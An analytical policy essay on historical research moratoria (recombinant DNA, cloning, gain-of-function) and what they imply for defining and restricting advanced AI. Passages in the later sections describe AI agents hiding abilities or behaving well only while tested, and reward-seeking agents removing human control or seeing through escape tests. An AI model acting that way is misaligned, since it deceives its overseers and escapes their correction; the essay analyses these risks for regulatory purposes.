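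*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first dispute to a summer course in 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told the class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria would spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and he pressed Berg to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz dropped the plan and he eventually did too.

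In 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Biologists who heard him asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and it formed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer certain experiments, including those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria.

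The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Grace (2015) agrees in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That can only be true of work other scientists knew about, because the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time. Grace lists the cooperation of funding bodies, the size of the field and the prospect of legislation among the factors that seemed to matter. It probably also helped that the signatories were the most eminent people in the discipline.

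Berg's committee wanted the pause to last only until an international meeting could assess the danger. The meeting took place seven months later, in February 1975, at Asilomar in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers, journalists and officials. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants had agreed to let most of the work proceed behind barriers that matched its estimated risk.

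The statement set out four levels of containment:

- **Minimal risk:** researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench.
- **Low risk:** they also stopped using their mouths to draw liquid into pipettes, and used safety cabinets for work likely to produce a fine spray.
- **Moderate risk:** they wore gloves and worked in rooms where low air pressure kept microbes from drifting out.
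- **High risk:** they passed through air locks, changed their clothes and showered on the way out, while the laboratory treated its exhaust air and waste.

At the moderate level and above, researchers also had to use bacteria and carrier DNA that could barely multiply outside a laboratory. They had to test this weakness rigorously before relying on it. The statement still deferred a few experiments altogether, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

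Berg and colleagues admitted that their estimates of risk were partly guesswork, so they started with strict standards and expected to relax them as evidence came in. They also asked for research on unanswered basic questions, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab.

Funders then gave the scheme its force. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment, which applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). According to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), other federal agencies also adopted the guidelines, and most companies chose to comply.

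NIH loosened the guidelines as evidence accumulated, and Grace found that by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a single policy on all biohazards that would also cut paperwork for low-risk research (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The new policy would still apply only as a condition of NIH funding.

Commercial pressure began to test the arrangement before the pause was over. Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, and Boyer's work to commercialise them led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. Yi describes how a team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules in the subsequent race to copy the human insulin gene, and sees little evidence in that race that anyone was regulating the technology effectively.

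Criticism came from two other directions. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon turned firmly against it, and voted against the organisers' statement at Asilomar. Others complained that the scientists had considered only technical risk. The organisers had deliberately left weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda.

*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) studies twelve past moratoria and distinguishes three purposes: managing a risk, marking a position in a conflict of principle, and helping parties reach a bargain. The 1974 pause was mainly about risk. It ended quickly because the scientists had planned a meeting to end it, and because they had a temporary answer, containment, that they could adopt without settling how dangerous the work was. Human cloning raised a conflict of principle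 that no laboratory safeguard could resolve.

### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

After Scottish scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, governments hurried to prevent anyone from cloning a person. Almost everyone opposed reproductive cloning, which would produce a child with the same genes as someone else. People disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo to study it or obtain cells for treatment, but never place it in a womb.

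Countries restricted this research in different ways. In 1990, Germany passed a criminal law that ruled out most research on embryos. The US House of Representatives passed criminal bans on cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. Since 1996, Congress had instead refused to fund research that creates or destroys human embryos, which left privately funded work legal under federal law. Some state legislators wrote cloning bills so carelessly that, read literally, they would have covered copying any cell or molecule, or even the birth of identical twins.

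Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a public regulator, and prohibited keeping one for more than 14 days. The same rules applied to private clinics and state-funded universities. In 2016 the regulator allowed a team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of embryos for research, but placing an edited embryo in a woman remained illegal.

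In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding UN treaty against reproductive cloning. No government on record supported the practice, and a ban limited to it had near-unanimous support. The treaty failed because the United States and others insisted that it also prohibit research cloning, which countries such as Britain refused to give up. After more than three years the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity". Britain and China voted against it and continued to allow research cloning.

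In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their descendants could inherit the changes. Several American scientists had known of his plans but had not made them public. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade the procedure but carried no specific penalty. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later amended its criminal code to cover the implanting of edited or cloned embryos.

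In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and two pioneers of the CRISPR editing method, called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. Each country would voluntarily commit to allowing no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, took time to consult, and found broad agreement in its own society. Laboratory research could continue as long as nobody implanted the embryos.

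Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, declined to sign the call for a moratorium. She preferred strict regulation, because she thought a moratorium would have no clear end and offer no route to responsible use. The organisers of the scientific summit where He Jiankui had defended his work also wanted to set out a rigorous path towards clinical trials. Another objection was that many countries already prohibited the births of gene-edited babies, and a declaration would not stop someone prepared to ignore the existing rules.

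The proposal's fixed period partly answered Doudna, though supporters never specified how a country would know that its society agreed. The third objection is stronger, but it applies to nearly any rule. He Jiankui's case suggests that an explicit penalty and a duty on colleagues to report would have done more than another statement of principle. No binding global moratorium followed the proposal.

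The bans on cloned and gene-edited babies have held fairly well, but two conditions favour them. Breaking them results in a birth, which is hard to hide forever, and families that want to avoid an inherited disease can usually screen their embryos instead.

### Gain-of-function research before 2026

Gain-of-function research alters a microbe or toxin so that it becomes, for example, more infectious or able to infect a new species. Researchers do this mainly to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare for outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Opponents fear that an accident or deliberate misuse could affect people around the world, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research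 with Pathogens* explains. Some conclude that no likely benefit is worth the risk.

The controversy began in 2011, when two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread between mammals. Researchers in the field voluntarily stopped such work in January 2012. They planned to wait 60 days but waited a year, while governments wrote new rules.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House suspended new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. The pause applied only to federal money, but the government asked other researchers to join it. NIH stopped 21 projects and later let 10 of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a policy of reviewing proposals expected to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens.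 The biosecurity specialists Klotz and Koblentz considered the policy's principles reasonable but its review process too weak.

A broader policy followed in May 2024. It required special review for more experiments, but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of lax oversight, gave the policy an A minus for clarity in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

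That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to replace it within 120 days. The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and for its suspension in the United States until a new policy was ready. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), universities had already prepared to follow the 2024 rules. The replacement was issued on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late.

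### The test in the July 2026 policy

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for a class of experiments that earlier policies had subjected to review. It covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A scientist has to work through the definition in this order:

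1. Does the work involve a biological agent? The term includes any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, but this one has no list.
2. Does the work aim at, produce or carry a substantial risk of one of the seven outcomes? These are making the agent more harmful; disrupting immunity or a vaccine; making the agent resist treatment or escape detection; making it more stable or easier to spread; changing which hosts or tissues it infects; making a host population more susceptible; and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.
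3. Could the result do serious damage to society? The policy's examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and losses of agricultural trade.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, no federal agency may fund the work. Research falls into a second class if it only "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes and could also do serious damage. An agency may fund this research after an independent board reviews it to ensure it does not meet the stricter definition.

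The boundary between the two classes depends on words about probability. Under the policy, an outcome has "potential" if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial risk". A footnote adds that any contribution to medicines or vaccines should be weighed against the possible harm, so two reviewers could agree about the biology of an experiment and still classify it differently.

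The first outcome also includes making "mirror organisms", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Nobody has made one, but they might threaten all other living things. Governments rarely refuse, as here, to fund a technology because of what it might do once it exists. Some scientists consider a ban premature.

### Who decides, and what the policy leaves out

The scientist in charge must first declare in writing whether a proposal falls into either class. A committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution then helps assess the risks and benefits of any doubtful project. The funding agency checks the declaration and sends proposals in the second class to the board, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Projects tied to a declared emergency or critical to national security can get a review in 30 days. The agency makes the final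 decision on funding.

The board may also audit up to 25 per cent of the declarations that a project raises no concern. Suppose that a scientist wrongly clears one project a year for three years. If the board chose at random and always audited the maximum, the chance of at least one audit would be

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58 per cent.

A smaller audit programme would catch fewer violations, but an institution that commits one can lose its current federal grants and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

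Under the White House's high-risk life sciences policy, purely computational research, including the design of new organisms with software, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will convene agencies to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

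The prohibition does not cover most privately funded work. A university that takes federal life-science money must check all its biological research against the definitions and report any privately funded cases every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. A company that takes no federal money has no duty to report, and risks only its eligibility for future grants and contracts. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. The law on listed "select agents" does bind private laboratories, but it covers possession, use and transfer of particular pathogens and toxins, and has no general rule about making a microbe more dangerous.

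### The complaints about breadth

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objected that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that closing them off would weaken the response to future outbreaks. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quoted Lipsitch as saying that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, thought the policy was intended to discourage any research related to infectious disease. She also pointed out that scientists often do an experiment because they can't predict its result.

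The projects already on hold give some support to these fears. NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Other projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. NIH made these decisions under the executive order, before the new test existed, so they show how broadly cautious officials can read a vague rule, not how the new board will read the new test. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the projects were to stay suspended until agencies had issued their guidance, due in November 2026, and set up the new reviews.

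The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that some research is too risky to pursue, that the whole biomedical profession must assess its risks, and that scientists and funders should be accountable for doing so. He added that agencies would no longer assess their own work. The policy also states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

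His reply addresses a real conflict of interest in the old system, although the agencies still set up the board and decide what to fund. It does little to answer the complaint about wording. A test based on outcomes has an advantage over the earlier policies because it can cover a pathogen that nobody thought to list. But when a wrong guess can cost an institution five years of funding, many scientists will probably avoid any research close to the limits of the definition. Publishing worked examples along with the definition could have reduced this problem.

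### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI today is closer to biotechnology during the insulin race than to biology in 1974. Biologists then depended on a few public funders, worked in institutions that could review their plans, and usually wanted to publish their results. The most capable AI models come from private companies that pay for their own training runs, keep their methods secret, and sell the product.

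| Tool | Example in biology | Whom it binds | Likely reach over frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Those who agree | Weak while rivals gain by carrying on |
| Funding ban | US gain-of-function policy, 2026 | Recipients of public money | Small, since companies fund the largest runs |
| Containment levels | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Recipients of NIH money, and others by choice | Wide if a law requires them |
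| Licence | British embryo research, 1990 | Everyone in the country | Wide for work that a regulator can find |
| Criminal ban | China's ban on implanting edited embryos | Everyone in the country | Wide, but only for a clearly defined act |

A funding ban copied from the July 2026 policy would mainly stop university researchers, whose training runs are small, while the companies with the largest runs carried on. Governments could still put some financial pressure on those companies by refusing to buy from any that did restricted research. That would matter more to a company that depends on government contracts than to one with millions of private subscribers.

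A voluntary pause is more likely to work when few people can do the research, and only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. But each of them would lose sales and investors if it stopped while a competitor continued, and because they work in secret, a company could not easily tell whether the others had stopped. He Jiankui's case also shows that insiders who know about a breach may keep quiet. Any pause in AI research would therefore need protection for people who report breaches, as well as the methods for checking laboratories discussed in a later section.

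In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published safety levels loosely modelled on those for biological laboratories, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The Asilomar approach is useful because it doesn't require people to agree on the size of a risk before they act. Developers could treat a new kind of model as high-risk, keep it in a secure facility, and relax the safeguards if tests went well.

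The recombinant DNA rules are difficult to apply to AI for two reasons. First, a biologist who joins DNA from two known organisms can judge the danger partly from those organisms, whereas an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. Second, regulators loosened the recombinant DNA rules because the evidence was reassuring, but if the worst dangers of AI appear only above some level of capability, years of safe experience with weaker models will provide little evidence about the first model above that level.

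Licensing transfers best to AI, because it binds private companies and can include containment as a condition. The British system works partly because the regulator can count embryos and the time limit needs no interpretation. A regulator could also find and count large training runs, since each needs thousands of chips. Work on algorithms is much harder to license, because a researcher may not know in advance where an idea will lead. Gronvall's objection applies fully to a rule that requires AI researchers to predict whether an experiment will advance towards superintelligence.

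American officials could exempt computational biology because a virus design harms nobody until someone makes the virus, and the policy can apply at that step. AI research often has no such step, because a company can immediately run a new training method on chips it already owns. This strengthens the case for controlling chips and large training runs as well as ideas.

A criminal ban makes sense for the few acts that almost everyone rejects. The UN negotiations on cloning are a warning that even governments that all feared superintelligence might refuse a limit as low as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. Supporters of the draft can defend its breadth by pointing to uncertainty about where the danger begins, an argument that opponents of research cloning lacked. But they would have to persuade governments of this separately, and a narrow agreement might come first.

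Any pause also needs a way to end. The scientists who paused their research in 1974 had a meeting to prepare for, but the bird-flu pause of 2012 ran far past its planned end date, and the projects suspended in 2025 had no end date. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, so in Herzog and Parson's terms it combines a moratorium about risk with one about principle. Research might satisfy the first condition, but people could accept that a system was safe and still not want it built. A drafter who adopts both conditions should therefore name one body to judge the safety evidence and another to decide for the public, and set a date by which each must report.

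## Defining the restricted class of AI in words

Licensing or banning a class of AI systems requires defining it first. This is hard when the definition depends on results that scientists can't predict, as in the American gain-of-function policy. For AI, drafters have proposed defining the class by the disaster a system could cause, what it can do, how its developers built it, or how long it acts without human involvement.

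The Institute for Law & AI collected 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI. Its review cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who says that a good legal definition covers neither too much nor too little, and is precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others want developers to be able to tell, before they release a model and ideally before they build it, whether a rule covers it. This matters most for a technology-based control, which has to prevent restricted systems from being built. An inspector must also be able to reach the same answer from evidence.

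A couple of badly chosen words can create a large loophole. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s prohibits placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

### Superintelligence defined by the disaster it could cause

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Article II of a draft treaty that accompanies the book online defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

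The definition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* depends instead on outperforming all humans, so the two definitions can classify the same AI differently. An AI that was brilliant at biology and strategy but poor at law might be able to destroy humanity without outperforming everyone at everything. An AI that did outperform everyone might still be unable to destroy humanity if people had built good enough defences.

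Taken alone, the treaty draft's definition fails all three tests. A developer can't know in advance that a model could destroy humanity, and an inspector can't safely find out. The definition also omits an AI that could kill a hundred million people but not everyone.

The drafters deal with this by adding a presumption that any developer who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation from the treaty's international agency was trying to create superintelligence. Nobody has to prove what the system could do or what its developer wanted. The draft also defines a wider class of "dangerous AI activities", which the parties can revise and which includes steps well before the creation of superintelligence.

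The presumption resembles the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that a developer who wants to exceed the limits needs permission even if the purpose is good.

In practice, a developer can ignore the words about destroying humanity and look up the limits. This makes the rule clear in advance and gives inspectors something to measure, but the rule identifies dangerous models only as accurately as the limits do. It would cover a very large model that only predicts the weather, unless the agency authorised it, and would miss a dangerous model trained below the limits.

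### A lawyer's objection, and the replies

Katalina Hernandez, a corporate lawyer who moved into AI safety, objects to definitions of this kind in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do. She argues that a law that bans only "whatever leads to extinction" can't apply until nobody is left to enforce it.

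Other laws already apply before harm occurs. European data protection authorities can fine a company for weak security even if nobody has broken in. Under American export law, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. Hernandez wants AI law to define the precursors of disaster as exactly as nuclear inspectors define theirs, for example as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

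She accepts that courts routinely handle vague terms. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter does a terrible wrong, but society survives it, and the threat of prison keeps most people well away from either crime. She expects an AI ban to follow the EU AI Act and rely on fines. Companies would then treat the ban as multinationals treat tax law, staying just within its wording while defeating much of its purpose.

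Some readers doubted that anyone had proposed the kind of law Hernandez attacked, because most proposals they knew of would limit chips or computation. Hernandez conceded that her claim was too broad and said she had mainly meant campaigners' language. The treaty draft supports the readers, because its presumption applies before any harm occurs.

A second reply was that nobody yet knows where the danger begins, so a law should start too broad and narrow as knowledge improves. One reader suggested defining AGI as everything except a "verifiably incapable system", such as a model trained only on protein structures. Another objected that the same method would classify a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon, since water contains a little deuterium, which can fuel fusion. A third answered that simple facts rule out most objects, since nothing made of paper or built to a 1925 design is a nuclear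 weapon.

That answer partly works for AI. Old models, very small models and models trained on one narrow kind of data are easy to clear. But while physicists know the smallest mass that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI, so the range of doubtful cases would be large and would include the most valuable products.

Other readers questioned whether the line had to be precise. A commenter with experience close to Japan's tax authority described officials who keep the line vague and judge when a company has broken the spirit of the law. They publish answers to companies' questions, but don't consider themselves bound by an answer if someone exploits it in bad faith. Hernandez feared that companies would move their riskiest projects abroad. Rival governments are also unlikely to let an international agency use that much discretion against their own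 companies.

The former American ban on assault weapons shows that a definition can be precise without identifying the most dangerous weapons. Hernandez praised the ban for listing particular models, features and magazine sizes. A commenter pointed out that many of the features were cosmetic, while some more powerful hunting rifles remained legal. Her demand for exact thresholds is reasonable only if they measure something closely connected to the danger.

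### Classes based on what a system can do

Hernandez gives three examples of capabilities a ban might name: copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale, and deceiving people systematically. These capabilities are much more closely tied to the danger than the number of chips is. A ban that names them would also cover any system that gains them, however its developers built it.

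The ability to do AI research is another candidate, because a system with that ability could help build a more capable successor. A comment on Hernandez's post cites a 2021 definition by Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, which covers AI that can automate scientific and technological progress. The definition sensibly includes groups of systems as well as single ones, since a team of agents might do the work of a laboratory even if no member could do it alone.

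It is hard to say how much research a system must do to fall into this class. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) observes that agents can already write and run code and make algorithmic discoveries. If the class includes any AI that contributes to AI research, it covers an ordinary programming assistant whenever an AI company uses one. Limiting the class to AI that can do all the research may mean that the ban comes into force after the feared acceleration has begun. A drafter could choose a threshold in between, such as completing a whole research project without human help, but an inspector would need to see the company's internal records to apply it.

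"Self-improvement" is just as hard to define. Osogami describes an agent that finds a good series of steps by slow search and then retrains its own model to perform them immediately. The agent has improved itself, but engineers do much the same thing when they train a model on its own best answers. A rule requiring a person to approve every change to a model's parameters would be easier to check than a ban on self-improvement, but it would restrict how developers work rather than what the resulting system can do.

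A developer can only estimate a model's capabilities before training it, usually from smaller models. After training, somebody has to test the model, and the tests have problems too. The Institute for Law & AI's review describes doubts about whether exams written for people, such as the bar exam, mean the same thing when an AI passes them. It also reports that some scoring methods make a gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, which could lead a regulator to think that a model had suddenly crossed a threshold.

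A more serious problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Osogami warns that an advanced agent could behave harmlessly during testing, or until a particular date, and pursue other goals once it is in use. He compares this with job applicants on their best behaviour and with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions only during official tests.

This makes capability tests better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that copies itself to another computer during a test can do so, but one that fails may be unable to or may be hiding the ability. Hiding is far-fetched for a weak model but becomes more plausible as models improve, so the tests lose value when regulators need them most. A law could therefore use tests to bring models into the restricted class, but should be slow to remove a model because it didn't show an ability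 in a test.

### Classes based on how developers build a system

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a class based on design. The authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, begin with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. If people can withhold the reward, an agent that plans far ahead has a strong reason to remove their control. The authors think the same incentive applies to any "long-term planning agent".

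The term means an algorithm designed to produce plans, which prefers the plans it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The host of the Center for AI Policy's podcast gave this definition from the paper when interviewing its lead author, Michael Cohen, in September 2024. Cohen and colleagues propose to forbid developers to build such algorithms only if they are "sufficiently capable", and to strictly control the resources needed to build those.

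They argue for forbidding these agents instead of testing them because a test could be either dangerous or misleading. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it a chance to escape. The agent might take a real chance, and a capable agent may recognise a fake one and behave well to pass. Cohen said in the interview that a method of tricking agents could succeed for years, and produce hundreds of papers, and still fail on the first agent that saw through it.

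Cohen's argument rests on assumptions he listed for an earlier paper. The agent must understand the world at least as well as people do, and seek information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must consider it possible that interfering with its own reward signal would increase its reward, and be able to test this while losing little. A takeover must also be possible. Cohen did not claim that developers will build such an agent. He also accepted that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but said nobody knows how to identify or make them.

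A developer can apply much of this definition before training begins, because the developer chooses what the agent will be rewarded for and over how long a period. An inspector with access to the training code can read both choices. Cohen has designed an agent that would avoid the danger because of one such choice. It works in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so influencing the outside world would not increase its reward.

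The words "sufficiently capable" can't be checked in the same way. Cohen suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources and type of training that would produce them, and he called computation a "crude" but possible measure. The design test therefore reduces the number of systems to worry about, but it doesn't show which of them are capable enough to restrict. Cohen expected the rule to stop some harmless systems too, and thought the way to stop fewer of them was better research into the boundary.

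Present-day agents are hard to classify. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because however good they become, they do roughly what a person would have done. In 2024 he called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" because they learn mainly by imitating human text and then receive some reinforcement learning, which he considered weak. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a larger part of training, for example by rewarding a model when its program works or its answer is correct. The more of a model's ability comes from this stage, the less the exemption for imitation applies.

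The category also depends on what counts as the system. Osogami describes agents in which a language model handles small tasks while separate software searches through possible plans. An inspector who looked only at the model might miss a long-term planner that an inspection of the whole product could find. The definition should cover the combination, so a company could create a restricted system without any training run, by adding software to a lawful model.

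### Classes based on how long a system acts alone

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would regulate agents by how much they do autonomously. An agent acts in a series of steps, such as searching the web or sending a message. Its designers can exclude any single step that is obviously dangerous, like launching a weapon. But they can't check every combination of thousands of harmless steps, and some combinations could do great damage.

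Earlier work on safe agents tried to identify dangerous states of the world and keep agents out of them. Osogami objects that nobody can observe the whole world or list all the states that lead to catastrophe. The agent's own actions are easier to record. The simplest form of his rule permits an agent to take T steps in a row once there is good evidence that every series of T − 1 steps carries very low risk. After those T steps, the agent has to stop or consult a person.

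Developers would submit a description of the permitted actions, the maximum number of steps with an explanation of how to count them, and evidence that shorter series are safe. A regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment.

How strict this is depends on how fast the limit rises. Suppose that a regulator starts at 10 steps and allows one more after every month without an incident. An agent would need 990 months, or more than 82 years, to reach 1,000 steps. If each good month allowed a series 10 per cent longer, the agent would get there in 49 months, because

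10 × 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 1,067.

By then, however, each increase would add around a hundred steps that nobody had tried. Each small increase could also add a risk too slight to notice, and hundreds of these risks could add up to a large one. Osogami wants regulation to slow the growth of autonomy, and presents his scheme as a starting point for research.

The count also depends on how a step is defined. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, not internal reasoning. If several agents work together, he would count their connected actions as one structure, so that a company couldn't multiply its allowance by dividing up the work. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Ensuring that an agent stops at its limit is also an open problem.

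A developer can easily tell in advance whether this rule applies, since the developer sets the limit. Inspectors could check the records of a company that cooperates. But the rule leaves the model lawful and restricts how people run it, which makes it closer to a use-based control. Anyone with a copy of the model could run it for longer, and an outsider would struggle to notice. The rule would also stop a simple agent that sorted thousands of invoices, but permit a highly capable one that gave a single piece of dangerous advice.

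### The long argument over autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade trying to define autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus.

Some early definitions described weapons that nobody was making. In 2011 Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* objects that this definition comes close to requiring general intelligence and fits no weapon in development. It adds that a government is unlikely to want a weapon whose actions it can't predict.

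China and Israel took opposite views on when to define the class, but both positions postponed any rule. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to the convention's fifth review conference, China told the members that they had to settle the definition before anything else. In 2017, Israel thought it "too early" even to attempt one, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*.

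Lawfare reported that China called for a ban on autonomous weapons in April 2018, a few days after issuing a paper that defined them very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once started and had to kill indiscriminately. A Chinese working paper for the convention's expert group (CCW GGE, 2022) kept both conditions in a list of five characteristics, which also included the ability to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An army has little use for a weapon it can't switch off, so China could support a ban on this class and give up almost nothing.

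The expert group later moved to a description based on what the weapon does. In September 2025 its members argued over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Each added function can only narrow the class, because a weapon must perform every listed function to fall into it. A weapon that selects among targets a soldier has already identified might fall outside the longer version.

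GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December, uses the longer version, which describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This agreement was provisional, since the members regarded no part of the text as settled until the whole text was. In a 2026 meeting recorded by the United Nations, Turkey joined the consensus on the group's text but said that its account of the weapons was purely descriptive and that its references to human control created no new legal standards.

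On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to spend up to two years developing rules, but left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but any single member could block them under the consensus rule, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a delay.

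*International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) listed the definition among the main disagreements. By November 2026 the members had a working description but still couldn't agree to be bound, so the disagreement over the definition probably resulted from the wider dispute as much as it caused it. Governments that build the weapons had good reason to prefer a restricted class that left theirs out, or no restricted class at all.

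An AI treaty would face the same pressure, and its drafters shouldn't expect better wording to persuade a government that wants to keep building. They should also be suspicious of easy agreement. A ban on AI certain to destroy humanity would meet as little opposition as a ban on weapons with no off switch, for the same reason.

### One coding agent under four definitions

This example uses invented numbers but describes a kind of coding agent that many companies now use. Its developer trained a language model on text and then rewarded it for writing programs that worked. The training used more computation than the treaty draft allows. A customer asks the agent to rebuild a payment system, and it works for eight hours without supervision. It takes 2,000 steps, of which 1,900 only read files or change a private copy of the code. The other 100 affect something outside that copy, such as a shared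 database.

Nobody seriously thinks that this agent could destroy humanity, so it isn't superintelligent under the wording of *Article II*. But if its developer trained it without authorisation after the treaty took effect, the project is presumed to be an attempt at superintelligence. If the model is older than the treaty, the presumption doesn't apply to its original training, but any further training counts as post-training, which is also measured under the draft.

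Whether a class based on capability includes the agent depends on which capability defines the class. The agent might fail a test of whether it can copy itself, and it certainly can't run a research laboratory. But it could improve the code that an AI company uses for training, so it would belong to a class that includes any system able to contribute to AI research.

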